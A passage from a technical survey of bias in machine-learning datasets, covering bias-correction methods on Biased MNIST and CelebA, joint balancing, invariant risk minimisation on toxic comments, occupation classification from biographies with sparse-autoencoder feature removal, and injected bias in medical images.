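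| Background colour | 31.2 points | 3.1 points |
| Digit colour | 35.9 points | 37.3 points |
| Digit position | 6.7 points | 4.6 points |
| Distractor shape | 30.0 points | 35.6 points |
| Distractor colour | 29.5 points | 34.5 points |
| Texture pattern | 30.3 points | 31.7 points |
| Texture colour | 25.5 points | 29.2 points |

Upweighting nearly closed the gap for background colour, but five of the other six gaps grew. Someone auditing only the background would have judged the method a success. The background gap shrank through levelling down. Accuracy on images with a matching background fell from 70.3% to 42.0%, while accuracy on the others stayed at about 39%.

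The position of the digit had little effect because ordinary convolutional networks are bad at using absolute position. When the researchers added layers that give the network each pixel's coordinates, the gaps for position rose from 2–9 points to 11–26 points. So a bias that has little effect on one network can have a larger effect on another trained on the same data.

Shrestha and colleagues tested whether the problem disappears once every attribute has a label. They added labels one attribute at a time, starting with the attribute that standard training exploited most.

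| Attributes with labels | Group DRO | Upweighting | RUBi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.2% | 21.5% | 34.5% |
| 3 | 18.4% | 12.6% | 11.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 38.8% | 9.8% |
| 7 | 16.6% | 44.0% | 10.0% |

With all seven labels, RUBi did no better than guessing. Upweighting scored two points higher than standard training, but probably not because it had learned to ignore the attributes. Ten digits and seven attributes with ten values each make 100 million possible groups, and MNIST has only 60,000 training digits, so most images are almost alone in their group and get nearly equal weights. This makes the method close to standard training. Consistent with this, upweighting still had a gap of 33 points for digit colour, compared with 36 for standard training.

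Group DRO had similar trouble on GQA-OOD, a set of questions about photographs. When the researchers divided the training data into two groups, one with common answers and one with rare answers, it scored 46.9%, slightly above the 44.8% for standard training. With 115 groups, based on the type of answer, it scored 10.8%. They ran each experiment only once, but a drop of 36 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

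### Tuning on the test distribution

Every training method has settings to choose, such as the learning rate, the strength of a penalty or when to stop training. Developers usually train several candidate models and keep the one that scores best on validation data. Which model they keep depends on how the validation data weight the groups.

Shrestha and colleagues describe the possible weightings with one formula. If p_g is group g's share of the training data and a_g is a model's accuracy on that group, then

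Acc(α) = Σ p_g^α × a_g / Σ p_g^α.

At α = 1, the groups have the same weights as in the training data. At α = 0, they all count equally, which gives unbiased accuracy. At α = −1, the weights are inverted, so the rarest group counts most.

For example, suppose the standard and group DRO models for CelebA were two candidates and their test accuracies were validation scores. With the group sizes from the previous section, the formula gives these results.

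| Weighting | Standard training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 95.1% | 91.1% |
| α = 0 | 80.3% | 88.5% |
| α = −1 | 47.0% | 81.1% |

A developer whose validation data resemble the training data would keep the standard model, and one with uniform validation data would keep the other.

Unbiased validation data give a method information that the training data lack. On unbiased coloured digits, colour no longer predicts the class, so of two candidates, the one that scores higher probably relies more on shape. Choosing one of nine candidates conveys at most log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, but one bit is enough to decide between colour and shape. To build such a validation set, developers also have to know which attribute is biased and have labels for it.

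The main experiments on Biased MNIST also used unbiased validation data, even for the methods that need no attribute labels in training. *Learning from Failure* has a setting that controls how strongly its biased network exaggerates the bias. Its inventors fixed this at 0.7, but Shrestha and colleagues found that 0.1 worked best on CelebA and 0.5 on the digits. At 0.7, the method recognised 86% of blond men in CelebA but did badly on the other groups. Its top score of 56.6% was therefore achieved with some information about the test distribution. When the researchers varied α on CelebA, accuracy on blond men changed most for upweighting, group DRO and RUBi.

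The harm comes mainly from knowing the test distribution, much less from reusing the same test examples. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks in which validation and test data came from the same distribution. Choosing settings directly on the test set raised scores only slightly and left the ranking of models almost unchanged.

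When training and test distributions differ, the choice of validation data can matter more than the choice of method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued this in 2021 about models that have to work in new environments. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) recounts their finding that carefully tuned standard training matched most specialised algorithms once settings were chosen in the same way for all of them. They concluded that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

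### Tuning without unbiased data

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested correction methods with validation data that had the same bias as the training data. Most of their datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images. In the more strongly biased version of each, 98% of the images were bias-aligned, which left eight training images and two validation images in each bias-conflicting group.

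In the simplest dataset, the network had to classify a small square as dark or bright, and the brightness of the background was the misleading attribute. With standard training, the network scored 97.5% on the biased validation data and 51.1% on a uniform test set, about the same as guessing.

The researchers had group labels, so they could choose settings by unbiased accuracy on the validation data. But with two images in a group, the only possible accuracies are 0%, 50% and 100%. A model that classifies 80% of such images correctly gets both right 64% of the time, and one that only guesses gets both right 25% of the time. If developers try dozens of settings, some poor models will score well by luck and some good ones will score badly.

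This happened with a method that removes the attribute from a network's internal features at one chosen layer. For hair colour in one version of the CelebA dataset, removal at layer 1 worked best on the validation data, but removal at layer 6 worked best on the test data. On microscope images of ovarian follicles, the chosen model scored 76.6% on the test set, while a rejected one would have scored 81.1%.

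Group DRO, which had nearly doubled worst-group accuracy on CelebA in its original study, raised it only from 38.2% to 39.4% here. Poor tuning is one possible reason. Others are that the network had just eight blond men to learn from and that Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to a network that had already learned the bias. Their most consistent method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, generates altered images and has a "teacher" label them. In the experiments, the teacher was a network trained on unbiased data, standing in for a human expert, so its labels were another source of information from outside the biased dataset.

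Some methods now avoid attribute labels even in tuning, a setting that Asaad and colleagues call more realistic and more challenging. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) slightly alters the training images after a network has finished learning. Predictions for bias-conflicting images flip far more often, probably because the network has memorised them individually, so the flips show which images need more weight. Without group labels at any stage, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true group labels guided the rebalancing. This is good evidence that tuning does not always need attribute labels, but Waterbirds has only one planted attribute, and the result may not carry over to data with seven.

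### When balanced training data are not enough

The failures on Biased MNIST could be faults of particular algorithms. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, studied a simpler remedy, which is to make attribute and label independent in the training data. They call this joint balancing. With x for the input, y for the label and a for the attribute, it turns the training distribution P into

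Q(x, y, a) = P(x, y, a) × P(y) × P(a) / P(y, a).

The last part of the formula is a weight, which is below 1 for combinations of label and attribute that are more common than chance would predict and above 1 for rarer ones. Developers can apply it to the loss or approximate it by dropping examples from the combinations weighted below 1. The base rates of label and attribute stay the same, so Q is unbiased but not necessarily uniform.

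In one experiment, a network had to tell digits below 5 from digits of 5 or more. A strip of coloured noise covered the top of each image and was red for 95% of the small digits and 10% of the large ones. Since the two classes were about equally common, 52.5% of all strips were red. A small digit with a red strip gets a weight of 0.525 / 0.95, or about 0.55, and a small digit with a blue strip gets 0.475 / 0.05, or 9.5.

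Whether this works depends on the causes behind the data, which Schrouff and colleagues draw as graphs with arrows from causes to effects. They compare four cases:

- **Separate features.** A hidden common cause links label and attribute. The label determines one part of the image (the digit), and the attribute determines another (the colour of the strip).
- **A second factor.** The set-up is the same, but another attribute is also linked to the label and leaves its own mark on the image. In the experiment, this was a green cross on the left or right.
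- **Entangled features.** Label and attribute jointly determine one part of the image. In the experiment, the strip had one colour if the digit was large or the attribute was 1, and the other colour if neither was true.
- **Features that cause the label.** The arrow runs from the input to the label. For example, the text of a product review influences whether readers find it helpful. A hidden cause links the label to an attribute that affects other parts of the text. In the experiment, the attribute changed common words, for example from "the" to "thexxxx" or "theyyyy".

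The table shows accuracy on each model's own training distribution and on a test distribution without the unwanted correlations.

| Case | Training data | Training distribution | Test distribution | Worst group at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | Original | 93.7% | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Separate features | Jointly balanced | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Second factor | Jointly balanced | 76.9% | 64.7% | 55.5% |
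| Entangled features | Jointly balanced | 90.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% |
| Reviews | Classes balanced | 65.8% | 55.8% | 9.2% |
| Reviews | Jointly balanced | 57.4% | 58.3% | 39.9% |

With separate features, balancing more than doubled worst-group accuracy, and a simple classifier could no longer recover the attribute from the network's features.

With the green cross, the training data were balanced on the colour of the strip, but the cross still predicted the digit. The network scored 76.9% on test data with the same balance and the same bias. On test data where the cross was also independent of the digit, accuracy fell to 64.7%. A test balanced only on strip colour, the known attribute, would have missed this 12-point drop.

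The zero in the entangled case follows from how the researchers built the images. In training, a large digit always had the first colour, so the second colour was a perfect sign of a small digit. In the test data, the colour depended only on the attribute, and large digits appeared with the second colour for the first time. The network got all of them wrong, although it was right about 90% of the time on average in the other three groups. Balancing had made label and attribute independent, but it could not supply a combination of digit and colour that the training data never contained. (The paper's appendix defines the worst group by the attribute alone. That cannot apply here, since average accuracy would then be at most about 50%.)

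### How balancing can create a correlation

In the review task, joint balancing improved performance on the worst group, but Schrouff and colleagues report that it greatly reduced accuracy. The drop from 65.8% to 57.4% is an unreliable measure of this loss, because the two figures come from different data and only the first model could use the correlation to its advantage. On test data without the correlation, the balanced model did slightly better. Another experiment, in which the researchers also added a penalty on predictions that vary with the attribute, provides stronger evidence of the loss. At similar penalty strengths, models trained on the original data were generally more accurate than models trained on balanced data, across test sets with different correlations.

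An invented example shows how balancing can do damage. Suppose half of all reviews are well written, regardless of the attribute, and that readers find reviews helpful at these rates:

| | Attribute 1 | Attribute 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Well written | 90% | 60% |
| Badly written | 40% | 10% |

If the two attribute values are equally common, 65% of the reviews with attribute 1 are helpful, compared with 35% of those with attribute 0. Joint balancing brings both to 50% by giving more weight to unhelpful reviews with attribute 1 and to helpful reviews with attribute 0. Because unhelpful reviews are more often badly written, 42% of the reviews with attribute 1 are well written after balancing, compared with 58% of those with attribute 0. Balancing has therefore made quality and attribute dependent, although they were independent in the original data.

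A further correction may then do harm. A penalty that makes predictions independent of the attribute would suit the original reviews, but on the balanced reviews it also penalises the network for using the quality of the text. Schrouff and colleagues therefore recommend using the penalty without balancing for this kind of task. In the entangled case, a similar penalty applied within each class markedly improved worst-group accuracy. With the green cross, it reduced that accuracy to chance, probably because the network then relied on the cross alone.

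They also tried the diagnosis on hair colour in CelebA, where nobody knows the true causal graph. Balancing on gender raised worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4%, still well below the average accuracy of 83.9%. The penalty almost eliminated the gap in equalised odds but left worst-group accuracy at 14.6%, a sign of levelling down. The researchers suspect that another attribute is involved, possibly one without a label, but they infer this only indirectly, from how the network responded to the penalty.

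### People have many attributes

People differ in age, race, gender, disability, income and much else, and these characteristics are often correlated. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) points out that most correction methods assume a single known bias, while real image collections usually contain several unknown ones. Seo and colleagues built a version of CelebA in which smiling people tend to be young women and unsmiling people older men. If developers balanced such data on gender, age could still predict who smiles. A network that used wrinkles as a cue would still score well on a gender-balanced test.

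Balancing one attribute can weaken a correlation with another, as it did for the strip and the green cross, but this isn't guaranteed. Balancing only the classes can even create a new imbalance. In an example from Schrouff and colleagues, a quarter of the cases are positive, and the attribute is present in all the positive cases and a third of the negative ones, so it is present in half of all cases. Making the two classes equally large raises that share to two thirds.

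Balancing several attributes separately doesn't necessarily balance their combinations. Suppose an employer's records contain 100 people who were hired, 50 white men and 50 Black women, and 100 who were rejected, 50 white women and 50 Black men. Half of each group are women and half are Black, so neither gender nor race alone predicts the decision, but together they predict it perfectly. Testing for gender bias and racial bias separately would miss this pattern, which shows up only when the four combinations are compared.

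Such a test needs labels for every attribute involved, which often do not exist. CelebA labels each photograph for 40 attributes, including gender and youth, but not race. When Delzer and Bender used a clustering tool to look for gender in CelebA's hair-colour task, the tool often grouped the photographs by background colour instead, which was apparently correlated with hair colour in their sample. They had no labels for background colour, so they could not measure how much it affected each group.

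Even with complete labels, the groups soon become too small to measure accuracy precisely. Two age bands and five racial categories would divide the 180 blond men in the CelebA test split into ten groups of 18 on average, and an accuracy of 50% measured on 18 people has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Developers therefore have to choose which attributes and combinations to examine, and a good score on an unbiased test applies only to those.

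## Biographies and online comments

Researchers can change a digit's colour without changing its shape, but they can't edit text about people in the same way. A comment about Muslims might discuss politics in a Muslim country, insult immigrants or wish readers a happy Eid, and nobody could remove the religion without changing what makes the comment friendly or hostile. Researchers can still control the correlation between the group a text is about and the text's label by choosing which real comments or biographies go into the training and test sets.

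### A correlation that reverses at test

Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, did this with Civil Comments, a collection of about two million comments on news articles. Annotators rated each comment for toxicity, defined as rudeness or disrespect likely to drive people out of a discussion. For about 450,000 comments, they also recorded which of 32 demographic groups the comment was about. The sensitive attribute is therefore the group a comment is about, and the data do not record who wrote it.

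About 28% of the comments about Black people are labelled toxic, compared with 11% of all comments. A classifier may learn to treat the mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity and then flag harmless comments that mention it.

The researchers exaggerated this link for four identities: Black, Muslim, LGBTQ and "neurodiverse", which covers mental illness and learning disabilities. For each identity, they built two training sets and a test set of equal size. Half the comments in every set are toxic, and half mention the identity. Bias-aligned comments are the toxic ones that mention the identity and the harmless ones that don't. They make up 80% of the first training set, 90% of the second and only 10% of the test set. For example, most comments about Muslims are toxic in the training sets but harmless in the test set.

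### Invariant risk minimisation

The researchers needed two training sets to test invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method from the previous section that compares data from several sources, called environments. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed IRM in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). They argue that a correlation that varies between environments is probably spurious, and that shuffling all the data together destroys the evidence of this variation. If cows stand on grass in 80% of the photographs from one country and 90% of those from another, the link between cows and grass is strong but unstable, while the shape of a cow is the same in both.

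IRM looks for features Φ such that one classifier w is the best possible classifier in every environment. If R_e is the average error in environment e, the aim is to

minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ), where w must also minimise R_e(w ∘ Φ) in each environment e separately.

This is too hard to compute directly, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty. Φ now produces the final score itself, and w is a single number that multiplies it. The new objective is

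Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × Φ) at w = 1)² ].

A nonzero slope means that scaling the scores up or down would reduce the error in that environment. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose a classifier's only input is whether a comment mentions the identity. When it does, the odds of toxicity are 4 to 1 in the first training set and 9 to 1 in the second. Standard training on the pooled data gives odds of about 5.7 to 1, which is too high for the first set and too low for the second. The classifier's scores are logarithms of odds, so the best multiplier for them is about 0.80 in the first set and 1.27 in the second. The slope of the loss at a multiplier of 1 is therefore nonzero in both sets, and each set adds a penalty. A cue with the same odds in both sets would add no penalty.

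The method therefore depends on variation between the training sets. If 90% of the comments in both sets were bias-aligned, mentioning an identity would look as stable as any real sign of toxicity. Adragna and colleagues created the variation themselves, but they suggest that the sub-forums of a site such as Reddit might differ in this way naturally.

### A reversed test and a balanced one

Both models were linear classifiers that took as input a pretrained language model's numerical summary of each comment. The table shows their accuracy in percent. The columns for a balanced test are estimates calculated from the published scores.

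| Identity | Training distribution, standard | Training distribution, IRM | Reversed test, standard | Reversed test, IRM | Balanced test, standard | Balanced test, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85.3 | 80.6 | 48.2 | 58.1 | 68.0 | 70.1 |
| Muslim | 84.7 | 81.1 | 48.6 | 57.0 | 67.9 | 69.9 |
| LGBTQ | 84.4 | 78.7 | 55.7 | 60.5 | 71.0 | 70.2 |
| Neurodiverse | 83.0 | 80.3 | 63.0 | 62.5 | 73.7 | 72.0 |

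On the reversed test, IRM beat standard training by 5 to 10 points for three of the four identities. It also narrowed the gap in equalised odds from 49.6 to 29.8 points for comments about Black people, but only from 26.9 to 25.0 points for comments in the neurodiverse category.

The estimates use the formula from the first section, accuracy(r) = r × a + (1 − r) × c, where r is the share of bias-aligned examples. Since r is 0.85 in the pooled training distribution and 0.1 on the reversed test, there are two equations to solve for a and c, the accuracies on aligned and conflicting comments. For comments about Black people, the estimated accuracy of standard training is about 93% on aligned comments and 43% on conflicting ones, compared with 85% and 55% for IRM. The differences, 49 and 30 points, agree with the published gaps in equalised odds, which should equal a − c in this design.

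So on a balanced test, IRM's ten-point lead for comments about Black people would shrink to two points, and a five-point lead for LGBTQ comments would become a one-point deficit. If a method loses one point of accuracy on aligned comments and gains one on conflicting comments, its score stays the same on a balanced test but rises by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points on the reversed test. Avoiding the cue therefore raises a model's score more on a reversed test than on a balanced one, even if the model becomes no better at recognising toxicity.

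The reversed test also gives high scores to models that overcorrect. A rule that labels every comment about Muslims harmless and every other comment toxic would score 90% on the reversed test and 50% on a balanced one. Identity and toxicity share about 0.53 bits of mutual information in the test data, as much as in the second training set, although Adragna and colleagues describe the test data as unbiased. A reversed test is good at exposing reliance on the training correlation, but researchers also need a model's accuracy on aligned comments or a balanced test to check that it ignores the attribute.

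Demographic parity is a misleading measure on this test. IRM reduced the reported gap from about 10 points to about 2 for the Black and Muslim identities. But only 10% of the test comments that mention the identity are toxic, compared with 90% of the others, so a perfect classifier would have a gap of 80 points.

The researchers also used the test data to choose each method's settings. They tried 50 random combinations per method, dropped those that overfitted, and kept the one with the best combined accuracy on the training distribution and the reversed test. This followed earlier practice, and they limited the number of trials, but developers rarely have such test data.

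### Comment length as a stable cue

Adragna and colleagues added an explicit marker of identity to the input to test whether IRM relied less on it. Standard training lost 8 to 16 points on the reversed test, while IRM lost 2 to 6.

They then suspected that IRM was using the length of the comment instead. They represented each comment by word vectors, which are lists of numbers that encode the meanings of words. One version summed the vectors of all the words, and the other averaged them. The sum and the mean point in the same direction, but the sum tends to grow with the number of words.

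IRM with sums scored 62.3% on the reversed test, averaged over the identities. IRM with means scored 50.0%, the same as guessing, and did no better on the training distribution. Standard training with means scored 12.0% on the reversed test, close to the 10% expected from a model that uses only identity.

Length is a plausible explanation for the collapse to 50%, but the penalty may also have been too strong. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that a prediction based on no features is also invariant. A model that gives every comment the same neutral score therefore incurs no penalty, and too strong a penalty can push training towards such a model even if the words contain useful information.

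If IRM did rely on length, it used a cue that was stable across two samples from the same collection of news comments. Adragna and colleagues warn that the cue might fail on Twitter, which limits post length, and that a comment's length does not make it toxic. IRM also scored far below the 80.3% reached by a classifier trained and tested on comments that mentioned no identity, a figure the researchers treat as a rough ceiling.

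### Scoring natural comments by subgroup

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of benchmarks for shifts that occur in real data, includes a version of Civil Comments without an artificial correlation. This version covers eight demographic identities and is usually scored by worst-group accuracy. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) lists 269,038 comments for training, 45,180 for validation and 133,782 for testing.

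Pairing each of the eight identities with each of the two labels, toxic and harmless, gives 16 groups, such as harmless comments about Muslims. Groups can overlap because one comment may mention several identities. A classifier that treats the word "Muslim" as a sign of toxicity will do badly on harmless comments about Muslims, however rare they are, so researchers don't have to discard comments to balance the data.

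A low worst-group score on natural comments shows that a model does worse on comments about some identities, but the score can have several causes. Comments about one identity may contain more sarcasm, or annotators may disagree about them more often. Adragna and colleagues changed only the proportions of the groups between training and test, so a fall in accuracy on their reversed test is good evidence that a model relies on identity.

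### Biographies and occupations

Biographies raise the same problem in a setting closer to hiring. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies by searching web pages for sentences such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". The first sentence of each biography gives the person's occupation, one of 28, and a classifier has to predict it from the rest. The researchers inferred gender from pronouns, so the data has only two gender values. They chose the task because recruiters use software to find candidates, and that software has to identify their occupations.

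De-Arteaga and colleagues tested on a random part of the same data and compared true-positive rates for men and women. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons. A classifier based on which words each biography contained recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, so women made up only 11.6% of the surgeons it found. If a second classifier with the same error rates screened those candidates, the share would fall to about 9%. Across occupations, the under-represented gender usually had the lower true-positive rate.

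Deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" narrowed the gaps with almost no loss of accuracy, but didn't close them. Across occupations, the correlation between the gap and the share of women fell only from 0.85 to 0.74 for the same type of classifier. Another classifier could still identify a person's gender from the edited biography with up to 68% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The remaining clues included words such as "husband" and "women".

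### Removing gender cues by hand

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used these biographies for a harder test. Its training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender and profession coincided perfectly. Its test set contained equal numbers of each combination of gender and profession.

The classifier was a simple linear one on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Such a model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations, and the individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

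x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error.

Each direction v is called a feature, and f measures how active it is. The constant b is the same for every text, and most f values are zero for any given text. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something people can recognise, such as words about nursing.

The method, called SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the trained classifier's output would change if each feature were zero, and select the features with the largest effects. This produced 67 features.
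2. Look at the passages where each feature is most active and at the words whose probabilities change most without it. Judge whether it is relevant to the profession.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the classifier runs. The researchers removed 55 of the 67.
4. Optionally, retrain the linear classifier on the same biased biographies.

One feature was active on female-related words in women's biographies and made words like "husband" and "née" more likely, so the researchers removed it. They kept another that was active on "RN" and "nurse".

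The table shows how often the predictions on the balanced test set matched people's profession and their gender. For gender, 50% is ideal, because the predictions then carry no information about it.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Keyword method | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
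| 55 features chosen with labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The first two columns together give the accuracy on each kind of biography. The original classifier correctly classified about 99% of the male professors and female nurses, but only 25% of the female professors and male nurses. After SHIFT without retraining, the figures were about 93% and 85%. If tested only on new biographies of male professors and female nurses, the edited classifier would have looked about seven points less accurate than the original.

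Retraining on the biased data helped because the main gender features were no longer available, so the classifier had to make better use of the remaining features. The result almost matched that of training on balanced data.

The keyword method lets a classifier see only how similar a biography is to 20 chosen words, such as "hospital" and "tenure". For comparison, the table also has rows for features and neurons chosen with labels, where the researchers used the balanced data to find those that most influenced gender predictions. Choosing features by human judgement did as well as using the labels on average accuracy and better on the worst group. Human judgement failed with individual neurons because the researchers could not interpret them.

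### Where human judgement enters

No one can tell from fully biased data whether the task is to recognise professors or men. Marks and colleagues supplied this information by deciding that profession was the intended signal and interpreting the features accordingly. They used no additional labels, but they did use unlabelled text from another collection for the interpretation.

SHIFT is meant to remove unwanted cues that nobody has identified in advance. But in this experiment, the people who judged the features had also built the dataset and knew that gender was the planted attribute. A blind test would give the features to someone who knew only that the classifier was supposed to recognise professions. That person would probably notice a feature for female names. Subtler features, such as one for a medical specialty in which most staff are women, would be harder to judge because they could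 indicate both gender and profession.

The results also depend on how easily people can understand the features. Outside raters gave the most influential features in this task an average of 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, compared with 36.0 for neurons. The raters were machine-learning researchers with an interest in AI safety, so people without that background might find the features less clear.

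### A score for interpretability tools

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, turned the experiment into an automatic test of sparse autoencoders, called spurious correlation removal. They added more pairs of occupations, including surgeons and psychologists, and product reviews in which the type of product coincides with whether the review is positive. In each case, a classifier trains on perfectly biased data. The program then switches off a fixed number of features and measures accuracy on balanced data. The score is

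(accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy with unbiased training − accuracy before).

In the original experiment, SHIFT without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. A score of 1 means the removal recovered everything the classifier lost through biased training.

To automate the test, Karvonen and colleagues replaced the human judge with a second classifier trained to predict gender, and removed the features that contributed most to its output. They checked that the selected features made sense to people, but this version loses the main advantage of SHIFT because somebody has to name the unwanted attribute and provide labels for it. The score measures whether an autoencoder keeps gender and profession in separate features, not whether anyone would discover the bias.

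The researchers trained more than 200 autoencoders on two language models and also tested published ones. One design, Matryoshka, learns broad and narrow concepts together. It did best on Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters, when the program removed 20 features. Most other designs scored lower as their dictionaries grew, perhaps because a broad concept such as gender split into many narrow features. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, Matryoshka had no advantage.

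Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, recommends that researchers stop using the score. Chanin, who helped create SAEBench, tested a widely used autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B five times with different random seeds. The mean score was 0.17 when the program removed 10 features and 0.35 when it removed 500. Both are far below 0.86. The comparison is rough, though, because Marks and colleagues used autoencoders throughout a smaller model and chose the features by hand.

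Random variation was a modest problem. Two single runs with 500 features had to differ by about 0.09 before the difference was meaningful. The score also sometimes fell as an autoencoder trained for longer, which was a more serious problem. This happened with 500 features, and for two of four autoencoders with 10 features.

Chanin also built artificial data in which the correct features were known. A perfect autoencoder built from those features scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones when the program removed 10 features. Among the trained autoencoders, the score correlated with true quality at 0.65 when the program removed 10 features and at −0.64 when it removed 500, so better autoencoders tended to score worse with 500 removed.

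This is strong evidence against using the score to choose between similar autoencoders. When Chanin compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, a different one scored best at 10 features for each of three training seeds. The larger differences between designs in SAEBench may still be real. None of this undermines the original experiment, which measured a classifier's accuracy directly on balanced data.

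Two other studies, both cited by Chanin, raise doubts about autoencoders themselves. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that classifiers built on a few autoencoder features did worse than ordinary logistic regression when labels were scarce or noisy, or when the test distribution shifted. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found that random features matched trained autoencoders on several common tests. The clean result with professors and nurses is therefore weak evidence that the same procedure would remove a bias from a large commercial model.

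### Hiring and moderation

Suppose a classifier passes the balanced test and recognises male and female surgeons equally often. If 14.6% of the surgeons in a pool are women, about 14.6% of the surgeons it finds will be women, so it neither worsens nor reduces the imbalance at this step. Who gets a job also depends on who has a biography online, how the software ranks the people it finds, and whom the employer interviews. The biographies contain no data on any of these.

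Removing gender cues may not equalise the true-positive rates. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that men and women may specialise in different areas within an occupation. If the classifier recognises heart surgeons more easily than breast surgeons, and women are more common among breast surgeons, it will miss a larger share of women even without using gender.

A moderation program with equal error rates across topics can still remove comments about some groups more often than others. If it catches 90% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, regardless of topic, it will remove about 32% of comments about Black people and 19% of comments overall, given the toxicity rates in Civil Comments. Those toxicity rates come from annotators, whose judgements may themselves be biased.

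Removing a comment affects its writer, but the dataset contains no information about writers. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which language-identification software often failed to recognise African-American English as English. A toxicity classifier could similarly misclassify a comment about football written in that dialect, and neither the reversed test nor the worst-group score would detect the error, because the comment mentions no identity. To find such errors, a platform would have to compare removals across writers.

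## Medical images with injected bias

Jones and colleagues injected bias into medical training data by blurring images from one demographic group, deleting them or changing their diagnoses. They then tested the resulting networks on unaltered images to find out when fair representation learning, which removes information about the sensitive attribute from a network's features, makes diagnoses more accurate. They also proved that for ideally trained networks this removal is either pointless or harmful if the test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

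### Disease features and attribute features

Their description of a medical dataset has these parts:

- Z is the patient's true condition, which nobody observes directly.
- Y is the label in the dataset, such as a diagnosis from a radiologist's report.
- A is the sensitive attribute, such as sex.
- X_Z stands for the image features that the condition causes, and X_A for those that the attribute causes.

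In the first section's example of a skin lesion, X_Z is the lesion itself and X_A the pigmentation around it. Jones and colleagues call a distribution unbiased if

P(Y | X_Z) = P(Y | X_Z, X_A).

The attribute features then add nothing to a model's prediction of the label if it already has the disease features. Most benchmarks in earlier sections use a different definition, which requires the label and attribute to be independent. To distinguish the two, "conditionally unbiased" here means unbiased in the sense of the formula.

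### Presentation, prevalence and annotation

Data can violate the formula in three ways.

In a presentation disparity, the same disease looks different in different demographic groups, so P(X_Z | Z, A) depends on A. For example, if doctors tend to diagnose a lung disease later in women than in men, it will look more severe on the women's chest X-rays.

In a prevalence disparity, the disease is more common in one demographic group, so P(Z | A) depends on A. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a skin dataset from dermatology clinics. If some racial groups have worse access to these clinics, the proportion of lesions in the data that are malignant may differ by race.

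The reason this violates the formula is less obvious, because the lesions themselves look the same. Suppose an uneven border appears on 80% of malignant lesions and 20% of benign ones. If 20% of the lesions in one demographic group are malignant, a lesion with an uneven border has a 50% chance of being malignant. In another group, where only 5% are malignant, the chance is about 17%. The surrounding skin helps the network tell which figure applies, so it adds information unless the lesion alone is enough to determine the diagnosis.

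In an annotation disparity, people with the same condition get different labels, so P(Y | Z, A) depends on A. *No Fair Lunch* describes a language model that extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and makes more mistakes on Spanish reports than on English ones. X-ray machines leave traces in their images, so a network could learn which hospital an image comes from and reproduce the label errors typical of that hospital's reports.

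Each of these disparities can also be harmless, as the first section noted for prevalence. Older people have a higher risk of Alzheimer's disease, and breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) is about whether medical networks should be required not to encode demographic information.

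The data alone cannot show which case applies. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, stress that opposing causal explanations can fit any dataset equally well, so every way of reducing or measuring bias rests on causal and ethical assumptions. As a rough guide, *No Fair Lunch* suggests asking whether the disparity would still exist in an unbiased hospital. In their experiments, Jones and colleagues assume that the disparities they inject are unwanted.

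### A uniform test set can still be biased

Giving every group equal weight removes a prevalence disparity, because it makes the disease equally common in each demographic group, but the other two kinds of disparity can remain.

Suppose a test set has 250 X-rays each of ill women, ill men, healthy women and healthy men. The ill women had their scans at an earlier stage of the disease than the ill men, so their X-rays often show fainter signs of it.

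| | Clear shadow | Faint shadow | No shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill women | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Ill men | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Healthy women or men | 0% | 20% | 80% |

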